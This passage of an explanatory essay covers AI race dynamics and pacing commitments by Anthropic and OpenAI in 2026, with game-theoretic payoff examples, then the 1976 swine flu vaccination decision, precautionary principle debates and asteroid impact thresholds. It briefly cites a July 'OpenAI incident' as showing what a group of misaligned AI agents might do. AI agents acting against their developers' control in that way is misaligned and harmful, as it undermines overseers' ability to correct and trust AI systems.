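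A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reproduced a breakdown from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

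The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them didn't want a pause. People with very different estimates of p could therefore easily support the letter. Developing a way to slow down is a small burden compared with slowing down, and having the option is of considerable value even to someone who thinks they will probably never need it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the mild wording hid how dangerous many experts think AI is. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was worth it because it brought in more signatures.

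By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the OpenAI incident had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do if they were more capable. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic promised unilaterally to admit outside evaluators, but Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies and then between governments.

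On November 30 Amodei announced two measures that Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later ones. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that this moved the start from November to January, and that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

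The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold, so they recover most of the lost progress when it starts.

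Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland may both be right, because Amodei was describing the commercial cost and Lifland the effect on capabilities. If so, the training delay has a high C and a low e, as a lone slowdown usually does. It might still reduce the risk more than Lifland's figure suggests if Anthropic uses the time to make the model safer or harder to steal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much less impressed by the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

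OpenAI's commitments also depend on its rivals. Under the safety framework it adopted in April 2025, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This approach risks letting the least careful company help set the standard for everyone else. Anthropic, by contrast, starts without a promise to pause and lists the conditions under which it would make one.

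OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its framework. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have met that threshold, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made another proposal for joint action, in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

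### Why neither company slows first

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down. If both race, each earns 10 and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If both slow down, each earns 8 and the chance falls to 4%. If only one slows down, the chance is 9%, the company that races takes most of the market and earns 16, and the other earns 2. A catastrophe would cost each company 100 in the same units. Subtracting the expected loss from earnings gives these made-up payoffs:

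| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −7, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −7 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer slowing down together, which gives them 4 each, to racing together, which gives them nothing. But if B slows down, A gets 7 by racing and only 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets nothing by racing and loses 7 by slowing down. A is therefore better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

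A worse catastrophe can make companies willing to slow down together. If each company would lose 200 in a catastrophe, both get 0 when they slow down together, and a company that races while the other slows down gets −2, so neither gains by cheating. But if one company races, the other gets −16 by slowing down and −10 by racing too. Each company therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and this holds for any loss between 160 and 800. Above 800, each would slow down even if the other raced. Doubling all three probabilities of catastrophe has the same effect as doubling the loss, so a higher p(doom) can make a joint slowdown easier to sustain.

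Using a formal model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly found that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

In December 2025, David Tan, a finance researcher, offered a more pessimistic model. In the revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Tan argues that a larger potential catastrophe does nothing to restrain companies once a race is under way. Abraham and colleagues describe players who can still choose whether to start racing, whereas each player in Tan's model assumes the other is racing and decides only when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

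A simplified version shows why. Let V be the prize for deploying AGI first, K the cost of deploying it, q the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and D the cost of that catastrophe to each company. The company that comes second gets no prize. The expected payoffs are:

- for going first, (1 − q) × V − K − q × D
- for coming second, −q × D

The advantage of going first is the difference between the two, (1 − q) × V − K. D cancels out because the company suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys the AI that causes it.

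If V is 100, K is 10, q is 30% and D is 1,000, the expected payoff is −240 for going first and −300 for coming second, so the company goes first even though it expects a loss. If D were 10,000, the payoffs would be −2,940 and −3,000, and going first would still be better by 60.

Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these values of K and q, a company will go first for any prize above about 14. If D is 1,000, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is above about 443, so the region runs from 14 to 443. If D is 2,000, it runs from 14 to 871. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it increases the expected loss without changing the prize at which companies will go first.

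The result depends on strong assumptions. The players are alike, and the winner takes nearly everything. If one player doesn't deploy, its rival will, and a catastrophe is equally likely and equally harmful whoever deploys. The last two assumptions mean that a company can't reduce the risk by holding back. In the cost-loss rule, e is then zero, so no value of L can justify a precaution.

#### If one company is more careful

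Suppose A's AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's a 30% chance. With D at 1,000, A now gets −130 by going first and −300 by coming second. Its advantage from going first has grown from 60 to 170, and a larger D would increase it further. B, however, gets −240 by going first and −200 by letting A win, so it should hold back.

The same belief can therefore lead one company to slow down and another to speed up. If each company thinks it is the more careful one, both will race harder than they would if they thought they were equally dangerous, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the harder they will race. An honest comparison of the companies' safety would help, but few outsiders have the access to make one.

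#### If restraint changes the rival's speed

Speed may matter as much as care. Suppose that when A holds back, B no longer feels rushed and spends longer on safety, which cuts B's risk from 30% to 20%. A then gets −200 by holding back and −240 by going first, so it should hold back. If B hurries anyway, A gets −300 by holding back. In this example, slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the rival then slows down too, and nobody knows how OpenAI or a Chinese company would respond to a long pause by Anthropic.

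Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The events of 2026 only partly support this. After the July incident, OpenAI interrupted its training and Anthropic's Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, but both companies stayed in the race.

The winner-takes-all assumption is doubtful too. Companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so those that fell behind must often have recovered. Tan could reply that AGI would be different, because the leader could use it to pull permanently ahead.

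### Is the risk a roll of the dice?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

A company can almost certainly reduce some of the risk from its own models, because it decides how well to guard them, what to test before release and whether to hold a model back. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are some evidence of this. The company activated them in 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable, and other companies introduced similar measures. But these safeguards address misuse by people, so they are much weaker evidence that developers can use careful engineering to keep control of an AI smarter than themselves.

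Amodei's argument also depends on the stronger claim that one careful company can make the whole industry safer. He calls this mechanism a "race to the top". When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become interested in it too. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar scaling policies within months of Anthropic's first.

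How much this achieves depends on how many companies adopt the practices. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If one company cuts its own risk to 0.5%, that chance falls only to 19%. If the other four do the same, it falls to 2.5%.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best when the careful company leads, but that leading also speeds up its competitors. If its lead made the other four companies hurry, so that their risk rose from 5% to 6% each, the total would be back above 22%, and the careful company's caution would have achieved almost nothing. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but that record can't show how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic.

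His strongest claim is that the right choices can make the risk "very small". Lifland doubts that a slowdown within the United States could reduce it that far. He thinks that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore expects the risk to stay substantial without an international agreement. Someone could accept that the risk depends on people's choices and still think that companies cannot reduce it enough by themselves.

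### The charge that safety licenses racing

On November 18, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signers included Soares, George Church (who had also signed the warning about mirror bacteria) and the founder of a movement to speed AI up. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

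Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the center's charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its pause commitment, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge about the pause commitment is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company explained the February change in a public post. The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI policy, so their agreement is striking evidence of distrust in Anthropic, though it offers no guidance on what the company should do instead.

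In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, a company that uses the race as its excuse should put a lot of money and political effort into ending the race.

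In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacks the race to the top itself. He argues that Anthropic leads its rivals in two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade. Amodei lends the criticism some support by conceding in a footnote to his essay that the race to the top still works to some extent from second place. The case for staying in front therefore depends on whether the extra influence from leading outweighs the extra acceleration.

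Amodei gave Anthropic's side in an essay published twelve days after the statement. He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He opposes a general pause because he believes AI would bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

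This answers the accusation of hypocrisy better than the objection about racing. A company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, and the example with A and B shows that this belief is enough to make it race harder. The promise to stop is also hard to test because Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

### What would make a promise credible

Someone deciding whether to rely on a company's promise can ask what the company would gain by breaking it. In the payoff table, if both companies have agreed to slow down, one that secretly races gets 7 instead of 4. A penalty deters it only if the penalty times the chance of being caught is greater than 3. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty of 3.4 is enough. If they catch one in five, the penalty must be above 15. Better verification can therefore make up for a weaker penalty, but the penalty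 must be above 3 even if inspectors catch every cheat.

AI companies' promises are harder to verify than those of the biologists of 1974, who had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it. An AI company can benefit from a new model by using it privately to build the next one. The 14-day wait is a promise about this private use, so rivals cannot check it from outside. Amodei regards evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

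The companies would also need an outside party to judge whether the conditions for slowing down have been met. At present Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors are safe enough. Its board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The company writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

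Another reason governments may have to be involved is that competitors who agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel. Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A law could also bind companies that refuse to join.

The penalty for breaking a promise has been small so far. Anthropic changed its pause commitment before anything had triggered it, which is more honest than ignoring it in a crisis but no better for a rival that had relied on it. Nine months later, investors bought more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Caution may not cost a company much either. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the wait and the training delay, though investors may have concluded that neither would slow the company much.

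Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the winner share the prize. In the simplified model, with q at 30%, a winner who had to hand over about 43% of the prize would do no better than the company that came second. The other is to make a company pay for any catastrophe it causes. If it had to pay 2 × D, the two companies' combined loss, it would deploy only when the total expected benefit exceeded the total expected harm.

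Liability has a limit, because no court would be left to award damages after extinction. Tan replies that a company cannot know in advance whether a failure would be total or just very large, so the threat of paying for a survivable disaster should make it careful about both. That is plausible, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and Anthropic's valuation at its share sale was less than a two-thousandth of the $3,400 trillion loss in the earlier example. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but thinks it is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

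Companies that deal with each other repeatedly could also enforce an agreement themselves. Each could start with a short wait, such as 14 days, and lengthen it only if the others also waited. A company that caught a rival cheating would resume racing, and fear of this might deter cheating. This works only if companies discover cheating quickly and no single round decides the race. If the first company to deploy AGI gains a permanent lead, companies have the least reason to keep their promises when the danger is greatest.

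Lifland and colleagues propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Their plan would keep development paused while the evidence is unclear, whereas Anthropic's policy is to keep building until it has good evidence about its competitors.

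## Swine flu, 1976: a government commits before the evidence is in

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States against a new flu virus that had spread between people at only one army camp. The virus did not spread any further. The programme vaccinated more than 40 million people but stopped after ten weeks because the vaccine seemed to be paralysing a few of them.

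That outcome doesn't prove Ford wrong, since most precautions against a 10% risk turn out to be unnecessary. A stronger criticism is that the government committed to vaccinating people months before it had to.

### An outbreak at one camp

Early in 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Most had the usual strain, but on February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), a federal agency, found swine flu in four of them, one of whom had died. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, although doctors identified only 13 who had been ill.

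Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the virus. It also resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. But investigators searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and other countries, and found no further cases except in people who had been near pigs.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote it at the request of the following administration's health secretary and interviewed as many of the officials and advisers as they could reach.

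### From private odds to public certainty

On March 10 the CDC's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them privately put the chance at between 2% and 20%, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, but they gave these numbers in later interviews, and nobody argued for a number at the meeting. The range also excludes Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who thought a pandemic very likely. The estimates were for the chance that the virus would spread, not the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. Most advisers expected a milder disease, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. Someone who gave the virus a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of being as deadly as the 1918 virus if it did, would put the chance of a repeat at 1%.

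A few weeks later, some of the experts anonymously gave their estimates to Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), who used a probability of 10% to compare the programme's costs and benefits. They found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. A programme limited to adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The study appeared on September 30, the day before vaccination began.

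Officials described the risk in stronger terms each time they passed it on. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote on March 13 of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

When Mathews asked for the probability, an aide answered, "Unknown." He took this to mean it was above zero, which was enough for him to act. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that no official could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had been only "two or five percent". White House staff had a similar worry about Sencer's memorandum, which was sure to leak if Ford rejected it. One of them called the memorandum "a gun to our head". They expected much more blame for doing too little than for doing too much, so they were willing to act at a lower probability.

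### Two decisions with one deadline

The government had about two weeks to decide whether to order vaccine. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the year's supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not restart for several months. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, and his co-author Sencer give this as the reason for the hurry in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006).

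The government had much longer to decide whether to use the vaccine than whether to manufacture it, since nobody could be injected before the summer. Sencer's memorandum nevertheless presented manufacture and mass vaccination as a single choice, "go or no go". Vaccination is much harder to reverse than manufacture, because a government can cancel an order or leave the doses in a refrigerator but cannot undo an injection.

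Russell Alexander, a public health professor, raised this at the March 10 meeting. He was reluctant to put foreign material into 200 million bodies without clear need, and asked at what point the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate people to storing the vaccine. A *New York Times* reporter who was there told Neustadt and Fineberg that nobody answered him.

Sencer's staff had considered a stockpile the day before and rejected it. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, but the virus made people ill within days, and air travellers could spread it across the country before clinics were ready.

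On March 24 Ford met a group of scientists that did not include Alexander. He asked who favoured going ahead, and everyone raised a hand. When he asked for objections, nobody spoke, though one expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on injections until the threat was real. Ford then walked to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

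### What waiting is worth

Alexander's proposal would have preserved option value by letting the government decide about injections later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the idea a mathematical form in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land without knowing how much people will value it later. Because development cannot be undone, preserving the land keeps open the choice to develop it later. A planner who compares only the average benefits of the two uses will therefore develop too soon, even if they don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

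Later economists applied the idea to business. A firm that can postpone building a factory should build now only if the expected profit also covers the value of being able to wait. Research on climate change added that the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour delay, because waiting can be irreversible too. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere is also hard to remove.

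A made-up example shows both effects. Suppose the probability of a disaster is 10%, the loss would be 100, and a precaution that prevents the whole loss costs 5. Under the cost-loss rule the precaution is worth taking, because 5 is less than the expected loss of 10. But suppose a test that costs 1 will show for certain whether the disaster is coming. Someone who waits for the result pays for the precaution only if they need it, so the expected cost of waiting is

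1 + 10% × 5 = 1.5.

Waiting is much cheaper than acting now. If the delay halves the precaution's effectiveness, however, someone who gets a bad result pays 5 and still loses 50. The expected cost of waiting is then

1 + 10% × (5 + 50) = 6.5,

and acting now is better. The probability is still 10%. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the late precaution would still prevent more than 65% of the loss.

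*Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) discusses the 2009 swine flu, which, unlike the 1976 one, spread around the world. It notes that officials must act while the threat still looks modest, accepting a small but nearly certain harm to guard against an uncertain one.

Real tests are also rarely conclusive. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) adds the option of waiting to the meteorologists' cost-loss model. The best choice then depends on both the probability in today's forecast and how likely the next forecast is to differ from today's. Applied to temperature forecasts, the model led to better decisions than three simpler methods.

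The experts' private estimates in 1976 differed enough to matter. The table uses the numbers from the example and assumes that delaying the precaution halves its effectiveness.

| Probability of disaster | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of waiting for the test | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 5 |

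An adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 2% should do nothing, one who put it at 5% should wait, and one who put it at 20% should act at once. Nobody argued about numbers on March 10, so the advisers could agree without finding out whether their estimates supported the same action.

#### Making the vaccine without using it

Making the vaccine immediately but injecting it only if the virus reappeared was a better option than simply waiting. About three quarters of Sencer's proposed budget was for vaccine. If the precaution in the example costs 5, making the vaccine costs 3.75, and the remaining 1.25 can be treated, for simplicity, as the cost of injecting it. Assuming the CDC's routine monitoring would detect the virus at no extra cost, a stockpile that worked as well as early vaccination would have an expected cost of 3.75 + 10% × 1.25, or about 3.9. Stockpiling would remain cheaper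 than vaccinating everyone at once as long as the delay let through less than about 11% of the loss. Counting side effects as a cost of injection would make a longer delay acceptable.

Sencer was right to worry about speed. At a meeting in June, the CDC argued that most vaccination programmes would take two to three months, while a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. If so, a stockpile would have come too late for many people. But Albert Sabin, who had developed one of the polio vaccines and had supported Ford's plan in March, now favoured a stockpile. He said trained local volunteers could vaccinate everyone in an area within a day or two. One state health commissioner later claimed that a whole state could have been vaccinated in six weeks. The CDC's staff study had assumed a six-day working week and had not considered training a reserve of vaccinators in advance.

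Nobody had tested any of these estimates. The CDC also compared a stockpile with a mass vaccination programme on the assumption that the programme would finish before the flu season, which it had little chance of doing. The deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic began in August. If the new virus had followed the same timing, it would have arrived before anyone outside the vaccine trials was vaccinated.

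### A probability that could not fall

By July the southern hemisphere was in its flu season and nobody had found another outbreak. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Ford decided to continue. Neustadt and Fineberg write that most specialists felt the odds were falling every week, but "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'".

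A number could have fallen. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that a virus on its way to causing one had a 50% chance of showing itself somewhere by July. The probability of a pandemic after a quiet spring is then

(10% × 50%) / (10% × 50% + 90%) ≈ 5%.

In the table, that is enough to make waiting better than acting now. If a coming pandemic had an 80% chance of producing signs by July and none have appeared, its probability falls to about 2%, and doing nothing is slightly better than waiting.

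Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that experts state such numbers, mainly because experts who give different numbers have to explain why. Doctors disliked giving them and thought it unscientific. For those who refuse, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest Alexander's question instead: what evidence would make you change course, and to what?

### The insurers refuse

In June the insurance industry told the government that it would not cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. The insurers feared that 200 million doses would bring a flood of claims, many of them baseless, which they would have to pay lawyers to fight. One company's president told Neustadt and Fineberg that if the public was really in danger, the government should take the risk, because "it certainly could, we couldn't". An insurer could therefore accept everything the government said about the vaccine's safety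 and still refuse to cover it.

Congress had little sympathy for either industry until early August, when a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days swine flu was a possible cause. By the time the CDC ruled it out, a bill was moving quickly, and Ford signed it on August 12. Under the law, people injured by the vaccine had to claim against the federal government, which could then seek compensation from a negligent manufacturer.

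The law allowed the programme to continue but took effect only on October 1, so vaccination could not start before then. Sencer and Millar think the dispute also did lasting damage by suggesting to the public that "There's something wrong with this vaccine".

### Forty million injections

Between October 1 and December 16 the programme vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, twice as many as had ever received flu vaccine in one season. Sencer and Millar put the total at 45 million. Even that is less than a third of the 146 million doses the government had arranged to buy, enough for every adult. Take-up was therefore far below the 59% that Schoenbaum and colleagues had calculated would justify a smaller programme. The only new case of swine flu that doctors could not trace directly to pigs was in Concordia, Missouri.

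In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. More reports followed. Vaccinated people seemed to be about 11 times as likely as others to develop it. The CDC put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the CDC later counted 532 vaccinated people who had developed the syndrome by the end of January 1977, some of whom would have become ill anyway. Sencer and Millar still called the cause unclear in 2006, although a committee of the US Institute of Medicine had concluded in 2004 that the evidence favoured a causal link.

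These risks would have been acceptable if a pandemic had been at all likely. If a pandemic would have killed 1 in 10,000 people and the vaccine would have prevented 70% of those deaths, then, counting deaths alone, vaccination would have been worthwhile at any pandemic probability above about 0.7%. But by December, few people thought a pandemic was coming. Officials also felt they could not keep asking for consent when they could not say how large the new risk was. They suspended the programme on December 16.

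Six weeks later a different strain of flu, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only available vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, held a public meeting of experts on February 7 and agreed the next day to release the combined vaccine for elderly people and others at high risk. The estimated risk of paralysis had not changed since December, but these people now faced a flu that was spreading.

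News that Califano was removing Sencer came out during the same meeting. CDC staff saw this as punishment for swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg found that Califano's department had made the decision in late January, partly because swine flu had made Sencer less effective and partly because he had led the agency for more than ten years. Future directors could still conclude that they might lose their jobs over a false alarm.

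Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They were defending their own decision, but they also admit that starting vaccination because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate". Their argument is stronger for producing the vaccine than for giving it to people. Neustadt and Fineberg add that the CDC had overlooked how a false alarm might make people slower to believe the agency when a real pandemic comes.

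### Which side is the side of caution?

Ford later said he had thought it right to "gamble on the side of caution". His reasoning is close to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. The principle comes mostly from environmental policy, though people now also invoke it in debates about AI law.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a well-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Applied to swine flu, this rules out waiting for proof of a pandemic before ordering vaccine. It doesn't settle the dispute between Sencer and Alexander, who both wanted to act before they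 had proof but disagreed about which measure was cost-effective.

The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It says people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". If the activity is mass vaccination, Sencer would have had to show in advance that the vaccine was safe. No trial could have been large enough to rule out a side effect that struck one person in 100,000.

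The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. He thinks they seem to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. In 1976 a possible pandemic was a reason to start vaccinating in March, and a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome was a reason to stop in December. Sunstein's explanation also fits the people involved. Cooper's father had told him terrible stories about 1918, and Mathews sent colleagues a new book about that pandemic, while hardly anyone had heard stories about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

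The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), that the principle makes sense if it applies only in special conditions, which he borrows from John Rawls. In his version, decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the possible gains from a riskier option, and find the other options' worst outcomes unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

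If those conditions held in 1976, the principle supported Sencer's plan. The worst outcome of a stockpile was a deadly virus spreading faster than clinics could vaccinate, which was far worse than a few hundred cases of paralysis. But it is doubtful that the conditions held, because the advisers had rough probabilities, even if they kept them to themselves, and few expected another 1918. Under Gardiner's version, the dispute is over whether those estimates were too unreliable to use and whether a repeat of 1918 was realistic.

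Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality has two parts. The first, consistency, means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. If any possible serious harm were enough to require action, the rule would both require and forbid vaccination. A rule that required evidence of a plausible threat to many thousands of lives could justify vaccination in March without also forbidding it because of a rare side effect.

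Steel's second requirement is efficiency: choosing the least costly precaution among those that would work and meet the first requirement. This is the most useful idea for 1976 because it requires officials to compare a stockpile with immediate vaccination. Stockpiling was the better choice if clinics could have used the vaccine in time, but not if the CDC was right about how fast the virus would spread. Ford could not have used any version of the principle to work out how many weeks it would take to vaccinate a city.

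### An asteroid and thresholds set in advance

Space agencies had answered a version of Alexander's question before astronomers found asteroid 2024 YR4. Early in 2025, its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1%, the highest ever recorded for a possible asteroid impact, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Asteroid 2024 YR4 once feared to strike the Moon now appears harmless*. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) had already set out the thresholds for action. SMPAG, an international group that plans space missions against asteroids, worked on them with IAWN, the network responsible for warnings.

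| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start planning possible space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

Each action has its own threshold, so a warning doesn't commit anyone to a mission or an evacuation. Ground preparation has the highest threshold because planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid might land, which they can learn only as its orbit becomes clearer.

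ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* recounts that the asteroid crossed the first threshold and IAWN issued its first ever threat warning. Astronomers now put its size at about 60 metres, large enough for mission planning, but early estimates ran from about 40 to 90 metres. Its impact probability, at 3.1%, never came close to the threshold for ground preparation.

More observations soon ruled out an impact on Earth but left a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out too. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, give or take 800, and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

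The thresholds are partly arbitrary. SMPAG calls the 1% figure for warnings a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late, and says that people can easily understand it. The same 1% applies to an asteroid that would break some windows and to one that would end civilization, although the cost-loss rule would set a much lower threshold for the second. Still, agreeing on a rough threshold beforehand spares officials from choosing one while the public is frightened and their own jobs are at risk.

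Swine flu was harder because Ford's advisers had no agreed method for estimating the chance of a pandemic, whereas astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of impact from its orbit. The advisers also had perhaps six months to prepare, compared with more than seven years for the asteroid. But a trigger doesn't have to be a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine in March and tied mass vaccination to a second outbreak of a given size. The single case in Missouri would not have met that condition. The trigger would also have needed to require laboratory confirmation of swine flu, because otherwise the deaths in Philadelphia might have met it.

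## Frontier AI rules in the United States: acting without an agreed probability

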